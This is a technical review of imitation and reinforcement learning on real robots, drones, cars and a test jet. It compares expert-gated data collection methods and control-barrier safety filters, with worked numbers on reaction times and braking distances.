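At first the drone flew straight in a random direction until it hit something, and the accelerometer registered the moment of impact. The drone then returned to its starting point, using a camera to track its position, and picked another direction, repeating this until a collision left it unable to recover. The team labeled images from the start of each flight "safe to go straight" and images from just before the impact "not safe", and discarded those in between. They trained a first policy on these flights and then let that policy fly, so that later collisions happened where it was still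 making mistakes. As in pure execution in DAgger, the unfinished learner had full control, but there was no expert.

The network learned only to classify an image in this way. A hand-written rule applied the network to the left part, the right part and the whole of the current image, then turned the drone towards the side that looked safer. The drone's average distance before a collision ranged from 22 to 115 metres across six test environments, two of which it had also trained in. A policy based on estimated depth averaged between 3 and 26 metres. People steering by the drone's camera did better in four of the six environments, but the network-guided drone beat them in a bare hallway (115 metres against 96) and in the same hallway with chairs (87 against 69).

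These results show that a drone can learn from collisions to avoid obstacles. Gandhi and colleagues didn't train the same network on a pilot's flights, so we can't conclude that collisions are better training data than near misses labelled by an expert. A collision also shows only that the last few seconds went wrong, not which turn would have prevented it. That hardly mattered for a slow indoor drone, which can stop and turn until the way ahead looks clear, but a car sliding through a bend needs the right steering angle.

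This method is acceptable only if a crash does little damage to the machine and none to anyone nearby. Gandhi and colleagues flew a hobby drone inside a cheap hull that protected the rotors and was easy to replace. The machine must also detect the crash and start again mostly by itself. An hour of repairs after each of the 11,500 crashes would have added up to more than five years of full-time work. The 22 kg car fails these requirements, and so does almost anything that carries people or shares space with them.

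On public roads, a test vehicle can harm someone who has no part in the experiment. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) discusses the Uber test vehicle that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The vehicle failed to recognise the coming crash and would not stop unless its driver overrode the system. The crash shows why soft track edges and a replaceable hull matter so much in the experiments that went well, though it didn't happen in a trial of imitation learning.

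### Trials on real machines in 2025 and 2026

Newer trials have trained policies on real machines for longer and at higher speeds, usually with limits on what a bad policy could do. Most use reinforcement learning, which improves a policy from rewards instead of expert labels. Those trials show what it takes to let an unfinished policy control a machine, but not how well an expert's corrections work.

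Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues (2025), in *Drive Fast, Learn Faster*, started with an untrained policy on a one-tenth-scale race car. An ordinary controller drove the car, and the learner could only adjust the controller's steering by up to 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) and its speed by between −0.5 and +2 metres a second. If the car left the track or pointed too far from the planned line, the ordinary controller took over, drove it back and started a new attempt. The permitted angle widened after a clean lap and narrowed after the car went off the track. Within 20 to 33 minutes, on a single battery charge, the best policy cut the fastest lap from 10.41 to 9.26 seconds. The automatic resets were a large part of why so much practice fitted into half an hour.

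Siegert and colleagues, from the same laboratory, later dropped this safeguard. A car sliding sideways out of a bend can still point along the planned line, so a check on its heading misses the slide. The researchers gave the learner full control and relied on the operator to stop the car by releasing the drive button. Each stop gave the learner a penalty and became part of its training data. The operator had to stop the car often at first, but only occasionally after a few minutes. After 40 to 60 minutes of practice on four tracks, the learner trained for another 15 minutes on a fifth track with a more slippery floor. It then averaged 10.44 seconds a lap, against 10.97 for the best conventional controller.

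*Simulation Priors for Rapid Adaptation in Model-Based RL for Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes a more gradual start for a real car on an oval track. The first policy learned from simulation and 11 minutes of real driving with pre-planned manoeuvres. Each later stage added the data from earlier stages, and failures became less frequent.

In *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026) limited the difficulty of the drone's task instead of the learner's share of control. They point out that an agile drone flies so close to its limits that a small error can be catastrophic. Their 192-gram drone began with a cautious policy trained for a few seconds on a simple model of its motion. It then flew a fixed path repeatedly while a computer updated the policy from the flight data. An algorithm shortened the time allowed for the path as long as the drone was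 expected to stay close to the path, and lengthened it when errors grew. In about 100 seconds of flight, the drone's top speed rose from 2.0 to 7.3 metres a second without human intervention.

This method reacts to how well the drone is currently flying, which a coin toss can't do. But it depends on knowing where the drone is and where it should be. Motion-capture cameras supplied the position 100 times a second, the path was fixed in advance, and a conventional low-level controller carried out the policy's thrust and rotation commands. A drone that navigates a forest by camera has no comparable measure of how close it is to danger.

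The orchard drone experiment most resembles the woodland one. Wei and colleagues trained the drone only on real flights. The learner controlled only the rate of turn, while conventional controllers held the height and speed. When a crash seemed likely, the pilot took over, steered the drone back to safety and then returned control. Only the pilot's own commands went into the training data, so useful recording began when the pilot took over. Because the drone obeyed those commands, the pilot could see their effect.

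The pilot's first flights supplied 23,557 examples, and the takeovers in the next three rounds added 5,193, 2,507 and 630. After three rounds, the pilot was in control less than 10% of the time on average. Wei and colleagues also retrained a version of the woodland drone's linear controller in the same way. That version needed slightly less help than their own controller after one round, but clearly more after three.

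The team stopped after three rounds. As the policy improved, the pilot found it harder to tell whether the drone would miss the next branch, and tended to wait until the drone was close to crashing before correcting it. This made the corrections inconsistent, and training on them could make the policy worse. The team also tested no faster than 1 metre a second, because the pilot would have had too little time to rescue a faster drone.

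## Can a person or a monitor take over in time?

In gated collection, who has control depends on the situation rather than on a coin toss. The learner acts until a gate switches control to the expert, and the expert acts until the gate switches it back. The gate can be a person or a program monitoring the machine.

A person needs time to notice a problem and respond. Suppose one second passes between the first sign of trouble and the pilot's first useful command. This is a round figure, and an alert pilot may be faster. In that second, the drone that Ross and colleagues trained covers 0.35 metres at its indoor speed and 1.5 metres at its woodland speed. Pan and colleagues' off-road car covers 6 metres at its usual speed. Ren and colleagues' drone flew faster than 6 metres a second, and the quadrotor in *APG-Planner* (2026) reached about 11 metres a second in a forest.

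The correction also takes time. A drone that accelerates sideways at 3 metres per second squared, which requires a tilt of about 17 degrees, takes another 0.58 seconds to move half a metre.

| Forward speed | Distance covered in one second | Distance including the sidestep |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 m/s | 0.35 m | 0.55 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m | 2.4 m |
| 6 m/s | 6 m | 9.5 m |
| 11 m/s | 11 m | 17 m |

The dense woodland had about one tree per 3 × 3 metres, so neighbouring trunks were roughly 3 metres apart. On a straight path, the next trunk in the way is on average 9 metres ahead, if the drone and a trunk together block a strip one metre wide. At 1.5 metres a second, the pilot usually has the 2.4 metres needed to take over, but has little room to spare when the learner swerves around one tree towards its neighbour. At 6 metres a second, the pilot needs more than the 9-metre average, but might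 still manage in the park, where trees were about 12 metres apart.

A program can raise the alarm within one control step. At ten commands a second, an aircraft flying at 6 metres a second travels 0.6 metres in that time. A human expert still has to understand the situation and start steering after the alarm.

### A person as the gate

The pilots of the woodland and orchard drones took over when they saw a crash coming. Kelly and colleagues turned this practice into an algorithm, HG-DAgger, short for Human-Gated DAgger. The executed action is

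g · expert + (1 − g) · learner,

where g is 1 if the human judges the current state to be unsafe and 0 otherwise. The human decides when to take control and when to return it. The computer records labels only while g = 1, so every label is a command that the machine obeyed.

Kelly and colleagues argue for long stretches of undivided control mainly because shared control makes human labels worse. The woodland pilot already turned too far when the drone did not respond to the joystick. When a coin toss decides who has control, the machine carries out only some of the human's commands, which can feel like a delay in the steering. Drivers adapt to the delay, and pilots who sense that they have lost some control tend to overcorrect.

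The researchers tested HG-DAgger on a full-sized car that had to weave between simulated stationary cars on a two-lane road, so collisions did no damage. The expert could see the simulated cars and had a second steering wheel and set of pedals, while a safety driver monitored the car. The expert took control from the learner by turning the wheel and gave it back by pressing a button. Training began with a policy cloned from 10,000 labels, followed by five rounds of 2,000 labels each. The last HG-DAgger round had fewer because the learner needed so little help. The researchers also ran DAgger for comparison, with β starting at 0.85 and falling to 0.44 by the fifth round.

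In tests on the car, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger and cloned policies each had one collision, and they left the road once and six times, respectively. The reported rates imply that the DAgger and cloned policies each drove about a kilometre. A policy that averaged one collision per kilometre would have a 37% chance of completing a kilometre without one, so the difference between HG-DAgger and DAgger could easily be luck. Kelly and colleagues also warn that the data are too limited for firm conclusions.

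Their simulations give somewhat stronger evidence. HG-DAgger's error rates fell faster and more steadily, while DAgger's became unstable in later rounds, when the human had less control. Kelly and colleagues suspect that perceived lag was making the labels worse by then. The comparison can't confirm this, because the two methods also collect labels in different states. It also measures how well the trained policies drove and doesn't count dangerous moments during training.

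The test was fairly easy for the human gate. Obstacles were 25 to 35 metres apart, and in a related simulation the car started at 4 to 5 metres a second. At those speeds it would pass an obstacle about every six or seven seconds. The woodland drone covered the distance between neighbouring trees in two seconds. Kelly and colleagues say that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where the expert can't quickly recognise and react to an unsafe situation.

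A person also can't react to an obstacle they don't see. Ross and colleagues report that their pilot couldn't tell some obstacles apart from the background, which made those obstacles harder for the learner to avoid as well. HG-DAgger records correct actions only during the recovery, so it records none for the second before the takeover, when the learner is probably already steering badly. The learner gets examples of how to escape from close to a trunk, but not of the earlier turn that would have kept it away.

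HG-DAgger also uses the takeovers to set a threshold for an automatic monitor. The learner is an ensemble of neural networks trained on the same task, and its "doubt" measures how much their outputs differ. Formally, doubt is ‖diag(C)‖₂, the length of the vector of variances on the diagonal of the outputs' covariance matrix C. The threshold is the average of the last quarter of the doubt values logged at takeovers, since those takeovers involve policies closest to the final one.

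Kelly and colleagues then started the trained policy in simulated states on either side of the threshold. It had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre when started in states with doubt below the threshold, compared with 7.5 in states above it. The threshold therefore separates safer states from riskier ones, but the policy can still crash when doubt is low. Raising the threshold by a fairly small factor also made dangerous parts of the road count as safe. They used the threshold only to assess the finished policy and left its use as a gate to future work.

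### Predicting disagreement with the expert

An automatic gate doesn't need a person to watch all the time. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, introduced SafeDAgger, in which a second network predicts from the camera image whether the learner's action is close to the expert's. The learner acts when the network predicts that

‖learner's action − expert's action‖² ≤ τ,

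and otherwise the expert acts. They set τ to 0.0025 for a steering command between −1 and 1, so a difference of more than 0.05 counts as unsafe.

In a racing simulator, a cloned policy that did poorly alone completed its test laps without trouble when this gate was on. The expert, a rule-based program with access to the true positions of all cars, drove 7.11% of the time without traffic and 10.81% with traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the learner could drive the test tracks perfectly by itself. A human expert would need at least a second's warning to take over, and Zhang and Cho saw a similar trend in one run where the network predicted disagreement that far ahead.

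However, SafeDAgger collects expert labels only in states that the network flags as unsafe, and it retrains the network on these labels and on data from the expert's driving. If the network wrongly classifies a state as safe, the learner keeps control and the expert never labels that state, so the new data doesn't directly correct the error. The network also learns at first only from states the expert visits, so it faces the same distribution shift as the learner. Zhang and Cho expect it to handle this shift better, because telling a crowded road from an empty one is easier than steering.

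A gate with a single threshold can also switch back and forth rapidly whenever the prediction is close to it. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, use two thresholds instead. The expert takes over when

predicted difference ≥ β_H,

and control returns to the learner only when

measured difference < β_R, with β_R smaller than β_H.

The expert is already acting when the second rule applies, so the computer can compare the expert's action with the policy's directly, without a prediction. In three simulated tasks, LazyDAgger switched 79%, 56% and 46% less often than SafeDAgger.

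Switching control less often saves a human expert time. If each switch takes L time units, each action takes one, and every takeover needs a switch at the start and another at the end, then ten takeovers of two actions each take 20L + 20 units, while two takeovers of ten actions each take 4L + 20. But Hoque and colleagues assume that the task can pause during a switch. A robot folding cloth can wait for its supervisor to walk over, whereas a drone flying at 6 metres a second travels another 6 metres before it stops if it brakes at 3 metres per second squared, and something has to control it while it brakes.

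The LazyDAgger paper also tested both gates on a real robot that smoothed and folded fabric with human help. The robot succeeded in 8 of 10 trials with LazyDAgger's rules and 2 of 10 with SafeDAgger's. In two of the LazyDAgger trials and three of the SafeDAgger trials, the gate failed to trigger human help even though the robot's action was far from the human's. After a failed trial, the robot could simply start again.

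### Measuring the learner's doubt

The same difference from the expert's action is more dangerous close to a tree than in open air, so even a perfect prediction of disagreement can be a poor measure of danger. A single threshold for disagreement is therefore too strict in some places and too loose in others. Menda and colleagues developed two methods to address this. The first, DropoutDAgger, adds a measure of how sure the learner is of its action.

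DropoutDAgger runs the learner's network N times on the same observation, switching off a random selection of its units each time. This produces N slightly different actions. In familiar situations they should be close together, and in unfamiliar ones they should spread out. The learner acts if

(number of actions within τ of the expert's) / N ≥ p.

The machine then executes the average of the N actions. In a simulation of a running robot, DropoutDAgger was the only tested way of letting the learner act that kept the score during data collection level with the expert's. Pure execution, a direct threshold on disagreement and the coin toss all lowered the score. DropoutDAgger trained the learner about as fast as those three methods.

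Their second method uses an ensemble of separately trained networks. In the gate that Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, describe, the learner acts only if

‖average learner action − expert's action‖² ≤ τ and variance of the learner's actions ≤ χ.

They also tested each condition alone on a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak for the expert to recover it from every position. They counted a failure whenever the pendulum left the region from which the expert could recover it. With the variance condition alone, there were no failures in 30 repetitions of six rounds. With the disagreement condition alone, there were failures at both settings tested, and the stricter setting reduced them but slowed learning.

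Plots of the pendulum's states show what caused the difference. In some dangerous states, the learner happened to choose nearly the same action as the expert, although it had learned nothing about those states, so the disagreement condition let it act there. The variance condition kept the learner near states that the expert had labelled.

Zero failures in 180 runs is good evidence, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.7% per run. Both methods also compare the learner's action with the expert's during collection. A planning algorithm can supply the expert's action 50 times a second, but a human expert would have to keep steering while the machine ignored most of the commands. Kelly and colleagues blame this arrangement for poor labels.

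The variance condition assumes that unfamiliar states are dangerous, because a good expert avoids danger. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails when the task forces the expert close to danger. For example, a narrow gap between two trees may appear in every demonstration, so the learner's networks agree there, but a small error would still cause a crash.

ThriftyDAgger adds an estimate of risk for such cases. In the method of Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, the expert takes over if

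novelty > δ or risk > β.

Novelty is again the variance across an ensemble. Risk is 1 − Q, where Q is a network's estimate of the learner's chance of completing the task from the current state, with later success counting for less. In simulation, the learner trained this way threaded a ring over a peg in 73 of 100 attempts, against 57 for HG-DAgger, 48 for LazyDAgger and 24 for SafeDAgger. Removing either novelty or risk from the rule reduced successes to 49.

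Part of ThriftyDAgger's lead over HG-DAgger may come from extra human help. In successful training episodes, the human gave about 44 commands on average with ThriftyDAgger and 20 with HG-DAgger, so the ThriftyDAgger learner had more corrections to copy. In a study with ten people, each supervising three simulated robots, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger. People seem to struggle to watch three robots at once, so an automatic gate clearly helps in that setting.

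Two features make ThriftyDAgger less suitable for a drone. Its thresholds depend on how often the supervisor is willing to help. With a budget of 1%, the method sets each threshold at the level that 1% of previously visited states exceed, however many of those states are dangerous. It also needs data from the learner to estimate risk, so it first lets the cloned policy act without the gate. A failed attempt with a peg does little harm, but a drone could crash during this stage.

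### A region fixed in advance

In TubeDAgger, the gate doesn't depend on a network's estimate of its own reliability. Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025), in *TubeDAgger*, first run the expert many times and compute a "reach-tube", a sequence of regions that should contain the expert's state at each moment of the task. Each region is an ellipsoid with centre c_t, shape matrix A_t and radius r_t. The expert takes over when the state s_t is too far from the centre,

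‖A_t(s_t − c_t)‖ > β₊ r_t,

and returns control when the distance falls below β₋ r_t. Typical values are 0.8 for β₊ and 0.5 for β₋, so the expert usually takes over before the state leaves the tube.

The learner may disagree with the expert by any amount while it stays in the inner part of the tube. In simulation, this led to fewer switches than with LazyDAgger. Lemmel and colleagues give two different sets of counts. On a running robot, one has 84 switches against LazyDAgger's 536 before the learner solved the task, and the other has about 31 against 316. TubeDAgger's final policies had lower rewards than LazyDAgger's on the running robot (9,135 against 10,197) and on a four-legged one (7,740 against 8,013), but a higher reward on a double pendulum (9,360 against 8,651).

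A tube handles unfamiliar states better than a network can, since any state far from the expert's usual path is outside it by definition. However, it describes where the expert goes, not where the expert could still recover. The tubes in the experiments were also built to contain the expert's states with only 80% probability. A tube that is too narrow turns the method into behaviour cloning, and one that is too wide gives the learner too few corrections.

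The gate also has to track how far into the task the machine is. If a headwind delays a drone by one second, the gate compares its position with the expert's position one second further along the route, which is 6 metres away at 6 metres per second. Lemmel and colleagues list this need for time alignment as a limitation and tested the method only in simulation.

### Blending instead of switching

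Kobayashi (2025), in *CubeDAgger*, argues that switching itself is the problem when a robot must keep moving. A human responds late to the handover, and the sudden change from the learner's command to the human's can upset the robot's balance. CubeDAgger therefore blends the two. Each part of the executed action is the value c that minimises

Σ w_k |a_k − c|^p,

where the sum covers the actions of ten learner networks and the expert, and the weights w_k depend on confidence and agreement. The power p depends on how the proposed actions are spread out. With p = 1 the result is a weighted median, with p = 2 it is a weighted mean, and as p grows it approaches the midpoint between the two most extreme proposals. CubeDAgger also trains the networks to keep their differences within a set limit and adds slowly varying noise to the learner's actions.

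Kobayashi tested CubeDAgger on a four-legged robot that scooped up balls with a net under its body. With EnsembleDAgger's gate, the learner kept control early in an episode while making mistakes. The human had to exaggerate commands to take over, and the robot then suddenly obeyed them, which led to collisions with walls. The human found this so tiring that Kobayashi ran EnsembleDAgger only once. CubeDAgger completed three 30-minute training runs without such accidents. The resulting policies picked up all three balls in 8 of 15 tests.

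In front of a tree, though, blending has the same weakness as averaging. If the pilot commands full left, all ten networks output full right, and the two sides have equal weight, then Kobayashi's formula makes p grow without limit and the drone flies straight at the trunk. Even with 70% of the weight on the pilot's side, p is about 4.3, and the drone turns left with only 13% of the pilot's command. CubeDAgger is better suited to tasks where an action between two reasonable ones is also reasonable.

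### When the alarm comes too late

A takeover prevents a crash only if the expert can still recover, and agreement between the learner and the expert doesn't guarantee that. Both may choose the same hard turn when a crash has become unavoidable. They may also agree because they share a weakness. For example, a pilot who can't see a branch and a learner trained by that pilot will both fly straight at it. SafeDAgger's driving experiment measured disagreement only in steering, so a learner that steered correctly towards the back of a slower car but failed to brake would have counted as agreeing with the expert.

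Doubt can also be low when it should be high, because the networks in an ensemble learn from much the same data and may all make the same mistake on an unfamiliar image. As Kobayashi notes, their differences come from how their training happened to start, so it is hard to know in advance how large they will be or where to set the threshold. The woodland learner failed about every 40 metres. At that rate it would have failed about 30 times over its 1.2 kilometres of training flight, and a gate that caught nine in ten of those failures would still have missed about three.

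The longer it takes to take over after an alarm, the earlier the alarm has to come. In the one-variable example used earlier for the coin toss, the partly trained learner multiplied any deviation by 1.3 at each step. At ten steps a second, a one-second delay lets the deviation grow by a factor of 1.3¹⁰, or almost 14. The gate therefore has to raise the alarm when the deviation is only about one fourteenth of the largest one the expert can correct. If an algorithm takes over at the next step, the deviation grows by a factor of only 1.3, so the alarm can come later.

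The deviations that trigger such an early alarm are hard to tell apart from ordinary flight, so the alarm will often be false. The early alarm also limits which recoveries the data includes. With the threshold set for a one-second delay, a pilot who reacts in half a second takes over at about a quarter of the largest recoverable deviation. The data then includes recoveries from larger deviations only when the pilot is slow to react, and those are the recoveries missing from the pilot's own flights.

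The tests of SafeDAgger, DropoutDAgger and EnsembleDAgger are good evidence that gates can make data collection safer, but all three took place in simulation, with an algorithm as the expert that could act at once. The automatic gates that worked with people on real robots were mostly used for handling cloth or cables, where the task could wait for a person. On the robot that had to keep moving, a switching gate caused collisions.

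A gate for a fast drone would therefore work best if the expert were an algorithm and the gate directly tested whether that expert could still recover. None of these gates runs such a test, which would require a model of how the machine moves. Safety filters with formal guarantees also start from such a model.

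## Can a safety filter make an unfinished policy fit to run?

Reinforcement learning trains a policy with rewards instead of labels, so engineers use it when no expert can say what the right action is, for instance when a car should lap faster than any available driver. If training happens on the real machine, the policy has to control it while it is still bad at the task.

Unlike a gate, which hands control to an expert who can do the task, a safety filter leaves the learner in control and checks each action before it reaches the motors. As *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) defines it, the filter needs the limits the machine must respect, a model of how the machine moves and a bound on the model's error. If an action respects the limits and doesn't lead to a later violation, it passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter replaces it with the closest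 action that meets both conditions. The filter needs no information about the task, so it can keep a drone off the walls without being given the drone's destination.

### Braking before a wall

One kind of filter uses a control barrier function, a method that Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed with cars in mind. The function h(x) is positive when the state x is safe, zero at the edge of the safe set and negative outside it. At every step the filter solves

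minimise ‖u − u_L‖² over u, subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x).

Here u is the executed action, u_L is the learner's action, ḣ is the rate at which h changes according to the model, and α is a positive constant. The condition allows h to fall quickly well inside the safe set, but not at all at the edge. As long as the condition holds, h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt), so a machine that starts inside the safe set stays there.

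Suppose a drone is flying at speed v towards a wall at distance d, and can speed up or brake by at most 3 metres per second squared. The obvious choice, h = d, doesn't work. Its rate of change is −v, which the drone can't alter at once by accelerating or braking. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) covers extensions for such cases and for machines with limited motors. Here a suitable h is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop:

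h = d − v²/6.

If a is the forward acceleration, then ḣ = −v(1 + a/3), and the filter's condition becomes

a ≤ 3(αh/v − 1).

At 6 metres a second and with α = 1 per second, this gives:

| Distance to the wall | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 18 m | 12 m | +3 m/s² (no restriction) |
| 12 m | 6 m | 0 |
| 9 m | 3 m | −1.5 m/s² |
| 6 m | 0 | −3 m/s² (full braking) |

If the learner commands +2 at 9 metres, the drone brakes at 1.5 instead, but a command of −2 passes unchanged. With α = 3, the drone could still speed up at 9 metres and would not have to brake until it was 8 metres away. A larger α lets the learner explore closer to the wall but leaves less room for error.

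*A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) tests such a filter on an undertrained driving policy in four traffic scenarios. On its own, the policy averaged 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 collisions per 30-second run. It had no collisions with the filter, but five runs of each scenario total only ten minutes of driving.

Choosing the nearest permitted action can also leave a machine stuck. If the goal is directly behind a pillar, the learner keeps commanding the drone forward, the filter keeps cancelling the command, and the drone hovers in front of the pillar. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) is about these resting points. They can be stable, in which case a small push doesn't free the machine.

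### Keeping a way out

A suitable h can be hard to find for a complicated machine. The predictive safety filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, checks instead whether the machine will still have a way to safety after the learner's action. In a simplified form, the filter solves

minimise ‖u₀ − u_L‖² over u₀, …, u_(H−1),

subject to three conditions:

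- The states follow the model, x_(i+1) = f(x_i, u_i).
- Every state and action stays within its limits, with a margin for model error.
- The last state, x_H, lies in a terminal set where a simple controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely, such as slow flight close to a hover.

The machine executes u₀, and the filter plans again at the next step. The rest of the plan is a backup that the machine can follow if the learner's next action would leave no path to safety. This is a form of MPC in which the plan has to reach safety but doesn't have to complete the task.

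Suppose the drone is 7 metres from the wall at 6 metres a second, with ten commands a second, and the learner commands +3. After one step the drone would have 6.39 metres left but need 6.62 metres to stop. A predictive filter with no margin for error would reduce the command to about +1.9, and the drone would then have to brake fully from the next step. The barrier filter with α = 1 would already be braking at 2.5. The predictive filter intervenes later, which gives the learner more freedom, but the filter relies more on the braking distance the model predicts.

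Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained policies to fly a simulated Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, along a figure of eight. Without a filter, 82.8% of training steps broke a limit on position, speed or tilt. The share fell to 0.22% when they filtered the learner's actions, penalized the learner for each correction, and started every attempt from a state with a safe plan. They attribute the remaining violations to softening the limits so that the filter could always find a solution. The learner also needed less flight because it spent no time exploring states that end in a crash. Policies trained with filtered actions and safe starts reached 80% of their final score ten times faster than the unfiltered policy. With all three changes, however, each step took about five times as long to compute.

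### Learning on real machines

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tuned a controller on a real drone, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, without a safety filter or a model of the drone's motion. The controller set the drone's pitch angle from its position error and its speed, each multiplied by a gain that the algorithm chose. In each experiment, the drone had five seconds to move one metre, and the computer scored the result.

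Their algorithm, a version of SafeOpt, fits a Gaussian process to the scores so far. This statistical model predicts a score μ, with uncertainty σ, for every untried pair of gains. A pair counts as safe if

μ − 2σ ≥ J_min,

where J_min is the lowest acceptable score. SafeOpt then looks at the safe pairs that could turn out to be the best or could show that more pairs are safe, and tries the one with the most uncertain score. In 30 experiments it found gains that moved the drone quickly and smoothly, and never tried a pair that scored below the threshold. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which has no safety condition, would have begun with gains that make the drone unstable.

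The condition still allows some risk. If the statistical model is right, a pair of gains exactly at the limit has about a 2.3% chance of scoring too low, and in 30 independent trials of such pairs, the chance of at least one failure is about even. Engineers must also supply safe gains to start from. The grid for two gains had 10,000 pairs, but ten gains at the same spacing would give 10²⁰ combinations, and a neural network has far more than ten parameters.

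Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, trained a neural network on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Their method, SOOPER, starts from a cautious policy, in this case one trained in simulation. At each step a computer adds up the costs so far and a pessimistic estimate of the costs to come if the learner acts now and the cautious policy takes over afterwards. The learner acts only if

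cost so far + pessimistic future cost < d,

where d is the safety budget for the run. The estimate is higher where the learned model of the car is less certain. Each run improves that model, and the learner practises risky driving inside the model, where a collision does no damage.

Over five repetitions, the car stayed within the budget throughout training and ended with roughly twice the cautious policy's reward. This is good evidence that a policy can learn on a fast machine within a safety limit. But the limit applies to the expected total cost of a run, so it doesn't rule out an individual collision. Wendl and colleagues report costs but not how often the car hit a tyre, and they leave limits on particular states to future work. The method also needs a policy that can already drive safely, even if slowly.

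Comparable evidence for drones is scarce. Ren and colleagues note that learned quadrotor controllers typically train offline and stay fixed in flight. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues flew their policies on a real Crazyflie, five times each, but trained them in simulation. In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a filter protected a real quadrotor under a constant command to fly forward at 1 metre a second through a cluttered hallway. The filter steered it around and over obstacles until it reached a dead end and hovered. The drone never broke an original limit, but the combined barrier function dipped slightly below zero. A constant forward command is a demanding test for a filter, but it doesn't show how often a drone would crash while its policy changed over hours of training.

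### Learned pilots in a fighter jet

Aviation has a related approach, called run-time assurance, for software that engineers can't certify in the usual way. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, sets out how to build it. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the parts in *ASTM F3269*. The "complex function" is the software without assurance, such as a neural network that flies the aircraft. A safety monitor tracks the aircraft, the network or both, and if it detects misbehaviour, a switch hands control to a simpler "recovery function". An input manager checks the data that these parts use.

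The monitor, switch and recovery function must meet the level of assurance that the network's job would normally require. The network may fly only in conditions where engineers have shown that a monitor can detect a problem and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. This arrangement suits a policy that is still changing, because ASTM intends it to allow upgrades to the complex function, here the network, with few changes to the approval. The arrangement does not by itself prove that a particular monitor or recovery function works.

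Learned policies have flown the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, with a safety pilot on board as backup. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the AI agents had flown simulated F-16s before they first controlled the real aircraft in December 2022. The live flights showed some differences from the simulations, but no major problems.

*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the Air Force's own account, reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres against a crewed F-16 and went on to nose-to-nose passes as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was the closing speed, the aircraft were just over a second apart, so a pilot who noticed a mistake at that point could have done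 little about it. The safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights. The earlier, slower build-up probably mattered as much as their ability to disengage it.

Developers often changed the software overnight and uploaded it while the aircraft was taxiing or in the air, according to Aerospace America. Pilots also switched between agents in flight to compare them, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). The official accounts describe no policy that updated itself during a flight. The flights therefore show that teams can revise learned policies quickly between supervised tests, but not that a policy can safely learn in the air.

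The aircraft has since flown with live sensor data. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a real jet in eight flights. According to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the test school tried out safety rules in a parallel programme in April 2026 that stop an agent from breaking user-set limits. Such rules are closer to a safety filter than a pilot with a switch is.

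### Errors in the model and the sensors

A filter's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. Suppose the drone is 6 metres from the wall and approaching it at 6 metres a second, where h = 0, but a weak battery lets it brake at 2.5 metres per second squared instead of the modelled 3. It needs 7.2 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 2.4 metres a second, even though the filter commanded full braking when its model required it.

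Delays have a similar effect. *Aero-VPA* (2026) proves that its filter keeps a drone away from an obstacle if the drone follows velocity commands exactly. The real drone responded after a dead time of 0.24 seconds and then with a lag of 0.5 seconds. If the lag is exponential, a drone moving at 6 metres a second would travel about 4.4 metres after a command to stop. The filter predicts the drone's position to compensate, but the paper states that the version in use has no safety guarantee.

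In *LBA-CBF* (2026), a real Crazyflie drone carrying a swinging load violated its safety limit under an ordinary barrier filter, but stayed within it (h ≥ 0) under a filter that kept re-estimating the outside forces. A conventional controller flew the drone in both cases, so the failure came from the filter's model, not from an erratic learned policy.

Engineers can plan for larger errors, but they have to decide how large. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured a largest model error of 0.127 on the real Crazyflie, more than six times the figure for their main simulation. They set the filter's error bound at 0.052 because many of the large values were outliers, which a formal guarantee would therefore not cover. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that even minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second planning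 problem that always has a solution and guides the machine back towards states where the filter works, which helps after a small violation but not after a crash.

A filter that relies on a learned model can fail less visibly. In the simulations of *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the filter kept the barrier function h positive for a quadrotor throughout training. For two simulated walking and running robots, h stayed far below zero because the model's error was so large that the filter's condition was trivially satisfied and the filter did nothing.

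The filter also needs the obstacles' locations. A filter using the woodland drone's forward camera would not have detected the out-of-view trees that the learner hit. *FAITH* (2026) runs a learned filter on a real humanoid robot, which receives laser scans ten times a second and reuses each one until the next arrives. The paper acknowledges that its hardware demonstrations include no safety statistics and don't measure the effects of sensor noise or delay.

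### A safe set too small to learn in

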